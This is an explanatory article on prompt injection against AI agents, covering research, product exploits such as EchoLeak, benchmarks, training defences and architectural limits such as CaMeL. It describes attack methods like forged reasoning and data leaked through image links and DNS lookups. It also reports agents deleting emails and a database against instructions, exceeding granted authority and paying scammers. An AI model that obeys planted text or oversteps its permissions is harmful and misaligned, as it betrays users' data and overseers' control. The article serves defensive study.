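| 3 | The model treats the stranger's command as a request and writes a tool call to fetch and send the contract | The employee, whose assistant is now doing a task the employee never set |
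| 4 | The software runs the tool call with the employee's permissions | The company, whose access rules only check whether the employee may open and send the file |

The employee may still get a good summary. Nobody has stolen a password, and the mail server and file store have both worked as intended. Only step 3 went wrong, even though the model read the prompt and wrote what should come next, as it always does. Steps 2 and 4 are ordinary software, so a developer can change what enters the prompt or which tool calls run. Fixing step 3 means getting the model itself to distinguish instructions from quoted text.

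### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

Willison had compared the problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. A website might take the name that a visitor types and paste it into a command to look up that person's record. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the name, followed by a command of their own, a carelessly built site will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database then never interprets the name as a command.

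In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure is on its way. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or looks up data, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs and an applicant has hidden a line in one telling it to approve the application, the model receives both the request and the hidden line as tokens in a single sequence.

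David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, an established term for a component that is tricked into using its privileges for an attacker who lacks them, as the assistant is in step 4 above. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks rarer and limit the damage. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Filters that look for known phrases don't help much, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had already built the vulnerability into much of the web, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

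The practical advice doesn't depend on how far one accepts the theory. But even though a model only predicts tokens, it may still be able to learn to separate instructions from data. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as the one between a question and its answer. Researchers can test whether models have learned this one.

### Role confusion

Developers already try to teach models which text to obey. The software around a chat model adds markers that label each stretch of text as the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or the output of a tool such as a web browser. Training is supposed to teach the model that the system prompt outranks the user and that tool output is information, never a command. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on these labels or on how the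 text sounds.

The researchers first tested an attack designed to work only if the model mistakes someone else's text for its own. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer and then act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model write a passage in the target's style of reasoning, concluding that a harmful request was acceptable, and added it to the user's message. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied at most 4% of the time when given the requests alone or with standard jailbreaks. When the forged reasoning was added, three models complied more than 80% of the time, and the other three, all versions of GPT-5, complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

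The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. One absurd justification allowed a request about making drugs because the user was wearing a green shirt. But when the researchers rewrote the forged passages to keep the argument and remove the target's verbal habits, success fell from 61% to 10%.

Forged reasoning also worked on agents. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 26% of attempts on the smallest model and 0% to 2% on the others. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

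Ye and colleagues then studied the internal activity of some open models. They put passages of ordinary web text under each of the five labels in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. When they applied it to a short conversation about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and 83% when they removed all the labels. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's message, the figure was again 85%, and the classifier gave the reasoning passages only a 2% chance of being the user's. Across four models, messages written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output still scored 76% to 88% as user text.

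The last experiment linked this to hijacking. The researchers wrote 212 different wrappers for one command to upload a file, some of which just stated that the text came from the user. They placed the wrapped commands in web pages and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most. The link also held among wrappers that all attributed the text to the user.

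This is good evidence that style can override the labels when the two conflict, but the paper's claim that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model is too strong. The classifier learned to recognise the labels from neutral text, so the labels must leave some trace there. Rewording a command may also change how persuasive it is, and the experiments can't fully separate persuasion from confusion, although the green shirt makes persuasion a less likely explanation. The classifiers were run only on models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

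If the account is right, a model can resist every injection in a standard test and then fail against a new one because it has learned what common attacks look like, not how to tell where a piece of text came from. A model that treats anything resembling a request to upload a file as suspect will also sometimes refuse when its own user asks for an upload.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that training can never close the gap completely. Let s be the developer's instructions and u the untrusted text, and let C(s, u) stand for the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or save a memory. The property they want is

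if u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

An email should affect these decisions the same way whether it is in plain English, in an unusual encoding or followed by meaningless characters. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found gibberish suffixes that break this rule by turning a refusal into an answer without changing what the user wants.

The theorem covers systems in which a single network processes both trusted and untrusted text, has no tamper-proof internal separation between them, and also produces the control decisions. It assumes that developers enforce the property only by training on a finite number of examples. Most current chat models probably fit this description when nothing outside the model checks their decisions.

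The proof first asks how well anything inside the network could work out where a piece of text came from. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and "send" gets the same list in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. Let P and Q be the distributions of internal representations for trusted and untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

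½ (1 − TV(P, Q))

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a guesser sees a single word. Trusted text is "send" 80% of the time and "lunch" 20%, and untrusted text is "send" 30% of the time and "lunch" 70%. The distance is 0.5, and the best guess is wrong a quarter of the time.

Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in collections of system prompts also appear in ordinary user messages. They assume that the overlap remains after the network has processed each token in its context. They support this assumption with measurements on a small Llama model, but the statistic they use measures how far apart two distributions are, and it can take a moderate value even if the distributions don't overlap.

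A critic might reply that the model could go by position, because the developer's instructions always come first. The answer in the paper is that knowing where text came from doesn't stop the text from having an effect, which is the second step of the proof. At the point where the model makes a decision, it adds up information v from every earlier position j, weighted by its attention α:

update = Σ αⱼvⱼ (trusted positions) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (untrusted positions)

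If the second sum were always zero, the model couldn't summarise an email, because nothing in the email would reach it. So the untrusted text always contributes to the calculation that produces the decision.

The third step is that training covers only a finite number of the endless ways to write the same message, and good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. From these steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared network can guarantee the property for every input.

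That much follows from the assumptions. But the last lines of the proof conclude that the model gets an unseen version wrong, when the proof has established only that training can't guarantee the right decision. A model may well handle versions it has never seen. The property also differs from resistance to injection, since a model could satisfy it by refusing every request or by obeying every hostile email, however the attacker worded it.

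The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and it would hold equally for a model that failed on one email in a billion and one that failed on every second one. In the paper's behavioural test, two small models refused all five injections, although the injected text changed the length and tone of their answers. Pant and colleagues say that the theorem rules out only perfect prevention and that layers of imperfect defences remain worthwhile. The theorem does not cover systems in which a separate program decides which tool calls to allow, or in which the network handles the two kinds of text in separate channels. For developers, it is mainly a reason to look for guarantees outside the model.

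### Demonstrations against real products

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found an attack similar to the email case above. The attack, called EchoLeak, could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. The attacker had to send only one email, and the victim did not have to click anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attack devised by researchers got past several safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected commands, so the researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient of an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter should have removed outside links, but it missed one way of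 writing them. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image. Images could load only from approved sites, but one of those, a Microsoft Teams service, passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call this the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a product in use, but it was researchers who did so, as a test.

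ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI the same month, worked in a similar way on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address, and visit it. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the user's browser or company network, where monitoring software might have noticed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

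In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents them as four versions of one flaw. An attack that used poisoned memory fits that description, but one by the firm Manifold Security fits less well. Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched off confirmations, this happened silently. The attack involves no hostile text. The missing check is a kind of bug that conventional software has always had and, unlike prompt injection, it has a conventional fix.

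Attackers can also exploit agents' trust in documentation. In August 2026 researchers found unclaimed references in the llms.txt files of 120 domains. Websites publish these files for AI models to read. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* explains that criminals could use the references to get agents to install malware.

### Hostile text from real attackers

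Other people have planted injections with worse intentions. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported web pages carrying them. The most detailed account is *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the start of July 2026, by Zscaler, another security company. Zscaler found a website posing as documentation for a piece of Python software. Text invisible to human visitors claimed that an agent had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the page supplied a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. The site's owner had filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the software would find it.

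Zscaler built an agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and tested it on the site using 26 different models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text describing it as the official address. Two models accepted this claim, each in only one of Zscaler's set-ups, and none did when they could compare the fake site with the real one.

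The figure of four in 26 soon appeared elsewhere. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) correctly attributes it to Zscaler's sandbox. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) reports that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler's evidence doesn't show. The cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site charged, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier scams. The site also showed the same payment options to human visitors. Zscaler describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them, since the sandbox payments involved no real money.

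*Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools for indirect prompt injection that criminals are selling on closed forums. They include generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with injected text. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing such tools, but this August article draws on Proofpoint's report and so isn't separate evidence. The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron told SecurityBrief UK that the vast majority of reports so far had come from research and speculation, and few from real attacks.

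One group with real targets has also used injection to try to disrupt AI analysis of its malware. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) described a malicious script containing a prompt about nuclear weapons. Security teams now use language models to examine suspicious code, and the attackers presumably hoped that a model's safety training would make it refuse the topic and stop examining the script.

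None of these accounts identifies a victim who lost money or data because an agent obeyed planted text, but victims may not have noticed. An employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen what looked like a broken image, and ShadowLeak might have left no trace in a company's own records.

In the most recent case, the injected text came from a company the user had chosen to deal with. At the start of December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that ordinary queries were returning errors, some of which contained instructions for the AI agent running the queries. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked for the computer's login name and internet address, and for the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools. The developer sent none of this information, and there is no evidence that anyone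 else's agent did.

Alibaba Cloud said on 2 December that this was a measure against automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop returning such measures as prompts. That doesn't explain why the developer could also get the text with a single request, provided it carried the tool's exact identifying string. The developer had checked that the responses came from Alibaba's own servers, over a connection with a valid certificate, though one other user couldn't reproduce them. Alibaba was entitled to refuse the queries, but not to give the developer's agent a new task. Even when a certificate proves who sent a message, the agent still has to decide whether the sender has the right to give it instructions.

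## How often agents are hijacked, and what training changes

So few attacks on real users have been confirmed that estimates of how often prompt injection works have to come from tests. One of the largest was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with government institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

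In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other scenarios involve coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

The threat model favoured the attacker. Participants controlled only one part of one document or web page, but they could read the whole conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, and could try again after seeing its response. A real attacker would rarely know so much. However, each attack had to succeed within a single agent turn, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over a long conversation.

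In most scenarios, a hijacking counted only if the user wouldn't notice it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a separate judge scored whether its final reply revealed the attack. The published rates are therefore much lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and kept the attack out of its reply in about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but its figures imply that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

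More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a test of graduate-level science questions correlated only weakly with attack success rates (−0.31), and that correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The Claude and GPT models all did better than the other families, and Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. The competition's results don't show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from other things that models from one company share. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, but participants saw the models under random names, which leaves less room for bias.

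### What a small rate means

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5%, this gives 39% after 100 attempts. At 8.5%, it gives 59% after only 10.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher than 39%. It could be lower because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Nobody hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. If attempts were spread evenly, attackers' success rate in the other 13 would be about 1.4%. At least one of a hundred attempts would then succeed 76% of the time in those 13 scenarios and never in the rest, an average of 27%. But attackers also learn from their failures and reuse what works, which can raise the figure. When the organisers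 reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So once an attack has worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the chance that the same text will work again is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include success rates for repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 79% after eight, so most of the later attempts were apparently made on cases that were hard to break. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

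Rates are lower in later cards, at least for coding. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the June card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by Gray Swan. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and these results don't cover its newest model, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

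### Why other tests give higher figures

Three other studies from 2026 found much higher rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tested eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, using simulated versions of more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *LivePI* ran the agent OpenClaw on a real machine with working test accounts and a small cryptocurrency balance (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026). *INFUSE* gave 19 models long tasks to carry out by typing commands, and hid hostile instructions in the files and outputs they would read (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

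| Test | Where the attacks came from | What counted as success | Success rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People wrote them, and every failed attempt counted | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | A program refined them against one agent and kept those that worked | The simulated service showed that the attacker had reached the goal | 17.7% to 55.7% |
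| Zhao and colleagues | The researchers combined set techniques, channels and goals | A model judged the record, with checks of sent mail, payments and settings | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The researchers planted prepared instructions | A model judged that the text had influenced what the agent did | 3.2% to 41.9% |

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0% in the competition and 25.2% in Chen and colleagues' test, where every attack had already beaten an agent running GPT-5.1. Rates also rose within the competition when the organisers ran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker alter the descriptions of an agent's tools and its "skills", which are packaged instructions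 for particular jobs. Agents were more likely to trust these than an email or a web page.

The software around the model matters too. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46.7% in OpenAI's own agent framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test set-up and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22% still worked.

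In Zhao and colleagues' test, one design flaw accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks against the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, out of 169 attempts. OpenClaw labelled a message from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user, and all 15 attacks sent this way succeeded against every model. Without them, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 falls from 10.7% to about 2%. A model can hardly be expected to reject a stranger's message when the software labels it as the user's, but an ordinary software fix can correct the label.

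Judging whether an attack succeeded is also hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in Nguyen and colleagues' study, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut off many of its runs, so the figure doesn't show that the model is robust. Its rate was 11.4% under automatic checks for concrete traces of an attack, such as stolen files. Across all 19 models, the judge model found more successful attacks than these checks did (19.6% against 15.4%), but a comparison with human reviewers showed that it still tended to miss some.

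Nguyen and colleagues also found only a weak link between general ability and robustness. GPT-5 was hijacked in 26.3% of attacks, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished wouldn't notice the hijacking.

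### Teaching a model which instructions to follow

Since ability alone doesn't protect a model, developers train it specifically to resist injection. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of system prompt, user and tool output mentioned earlier. They trained a model on examples in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, and the right response is to behave as if the lower-ranked command weren't there. Other examples contain lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore all lower-ranked instructions.

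Later methods apply the same idea to injected data. StruQ starts with the actions a that a model takes when it reads a clean document. It then adds an injection to the document and trains the model to take the same actions anyway, by minimising

−Σ log π(aₜ | contaminated text)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each action. SecAlign instead shows the model two responses to a contaminated document and trains it to prefer the one that serves the user. SecOPD lets the model write its own response to the contaminated document, and uses a copy that sees the clean version as its teacher.

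*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained in these ways against fixed attacks from earlier research and against a search program that rewrites an injection up to 248 times, using the agent's responses as a guide.

| Model | Training defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks hijacked by the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
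| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 47.3% | 92.5% | 50.5% |

Training stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on the first two models, but it did much less against the search. It also made both models worse at ordinary tasks. The search figures come from only 40 tasks, so the improvement on Llama is a difference of two tasks. GPT-OSS-20B did badly despite its training in the instruction hierarchy, but without an untrained version for comparison, we can't tell how much the training helped. Participants in the March competition hijacked another model trained with SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter one from Meta, more often than they hijacked the Claude and GPT models.

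### Screening what the agent reads

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use a classifier, a smaller model, to check each document for signs of an injection before the agent reads it. In He and colleagues' tests with a small Qwen model, the classifier PromptGuard stopped every attack of one common type but let 31% of another type through. When PromptGuard finds something suspicious, it discards the whole document, including any information the agent needs. Under attack, the agent completed 26% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard and 44% without it.

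A classifier built for another purpose may help even less. Nguyen and colleagues tried Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which are designed to detect harmful content in conversations. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, they reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. An injected command to upload a file needn't contain anything that would look harmful in a chat. Adding warnings about injections to the agent's instructions worked better in this test, reducing the rate to 14.3%, though some models then completed fewer tasks. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and none was designed to get around the warnings.

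### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke 12 defences by adapting their attacks to the defence. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Their method is a simple loop that proposes attacks, scores how close each comes to success, and modifies the promising ones. Depending on the defence, they searched with gradients, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model learns from its successes), or a genetic algorithm that uses a language model to suggest changes. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, including ones where fixed attacks never worked.

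Two of the 12 defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker's task now appears to be a step in completing that request.

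Three other defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, depend on training with known attacks, and they also failed. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also notes that many defences first reported as effective later proved much less robust.

These results don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. A defence that makes attacks slow and expensive may still be worth having.

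### When a larger set of attacks gives a weaker defence

An obvious response is to train the agent on stronger attacks. Developers now use a language model to attack the agent, collect the injections that work, and train the agent to resist them. This is the language-model version of adversarial training, which gave image classifiers their most durable protection.

The attacking model usually learns by reinforcement. It writes a batch of injections for one task, and each scores 1 if it hijacks the agent and 0 if it doesn't. Training then uses

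advantage = (score − batch average) / standard deviation of the batch

If two injections out of eight succeed, those two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The attacking model becomes more likely to write text like the two that worked. A successful injection gets the same advantage whether it uses a new trick or an old one.

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more attacks had come out easier to hijack. That result comes from a paper by He and colleagues and needs careful reading. They compared two attacking programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PISmith*. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues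 then trained copies of the model on each collection and attacked them in three new ways. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each model by two methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of the actions a model takes when there is no attack.

The table shows in how many of 40 test tasks the most successful new attack hijacked the agent. The last column is for PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own attacking program.

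| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large. The others are differences of one or two tasks, which chance could easily produce. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The experiment also compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than no training.

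He and colleagues attribute this to the attacking programs reusing a few tricks. For example, once a program finds that an agent will believe a false claim that its task is already finished, it can use that claim on hundreds of tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include a bonus for varied text, but not for varied methods. RL-Hammer could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist only a few tricks, much as image networks trained on one-step attacks had no defence against attacks with many steps.

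PIPETTE therefore uses a language model to describe how each successful injection works, and builds up a list of known strategies. A new injection earns an extra reward of

success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0, and E measures how fully the known strategies explain the injection, from 0 to 1. Rewording an old trick earns almost nothing, while a new trick that works earns up to 1. PIPETTE also collected the most injections, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in all four comparisons. A large collection evidently does no harm if it is varied. But the three collections differed in size as well as variety, and nobody has checked the language model's scores for E against human judgement, so the explanation is plausible but not proved.

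He and colleagues also changed how the agent learns to defend itself. Ordinary reinforcement gives one score to a whole attempt, so an agent that ignores the injection but abandons the user's task gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE adds a score for each token the agent writes:

log [ P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it) ]

If a token has a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, its score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. The agent also learns to check whether each action serves something the user asked for before taking it. With both changes, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before any training.

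After this training, the share of test tasks that the search program hijacked fell from 17.5% to 2.5% on the Llama model, from 70% to 5% on the Qwen model, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. These are the best results among the training defences He and colleagues compared. However, the search used a small attacking model, stopped after about 250 attempts per task, and had no instructions written specifically to defeat PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on earlier defences used far more computing power and took each defence's design into account.

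## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even the best of these training defences didn't stop every attack. A developer can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what it can do when they succeed. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, and Pant and colleagues' inseparability theorem doesn't apply there.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

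In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a protected system folder, so it had permission to write there. Customers could also choose a file for its debugging output. One customer entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

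The compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the customer didn't. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, because it worked for two parties and had no way to specify whose authority it was using. The remedy was a capability, a reference to a file that also carries the permission to use it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

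Under the rule of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, each component gets only the access its task needs. In the email example, the assistant needs permission to read mail to summarise it. If its credentials don't let it send anything, it can't forward the contract, even if the model follows the stranger's command.

A rule in the prompt doesn't have this effect. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but not to act without approval. It started deleting emails anyway, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The inbox was large, and the rule was apparently lost when the software condensed the material for the model. Yue couldn't stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions. SmarterArticles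 also describes a study from that October in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

Yue's case involved no attacker. Neither did one that NHI Mgmt Group's *system prompts are not security controls in ai agent governance* recounts from an analysis by the security company Zenity, in which a coding agent found an access token with overly broad permissions and deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, now advise developers to treat instructions in a prompt as suggestions and to rely on "default-deny". Under default-deny, the software refuses every action that nobody has explicitly allowed.

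### Which powers to keep apart

In June 2025 Willison proposed checking agents for a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the data, but this kind of theft fails if the developer removes any one of them. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on all three.

It can be hard to find every route by which a hijacked agent could leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and five other institutions, describes an attack on the coding tool Claude Code. The tool asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running a common command that tests whether another computer is reachable. That command first looks up the other computer's address by name.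 Text hidden in a code file could get the agent to include a secret in the name, and the lookup carried the secret to the attacker.

Meta published a related rule that October, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or its actions must be checked in some other reliable way.

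Meta's rule covers more than theft because it includes actions that change something. The agents that paid $3 on the fake documentation site in Zscaler's experiment would pass Willison's test if they had no private data. They would break Meta's rule if a payment tool counts as a sensitive system. But Willison objected that two of the rule's properties can be enough to do damage. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing private data.

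Both rules are easy to apply but exclude many agents. An assistant that reads and answers a person's mail needs all three powers, and so does a coding agent that has access to a private project, reads outside documentation and can use the internet. To make such an agent safer without removing any of its powers, a developer has to control how data moves between those powers.

### CaMeL, step by step

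In March 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich proposed a way to do this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), adapts Hardy's remedy to language models.

One of their examples is a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which other people may be able to edit. A model called the planner sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

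1. notes = find the file "meeting notes"
2. address = extract Bob's email address from notes
3. name = extract the name of the document Bob wanted from notes
4. document = open the file called name
5. send document to address

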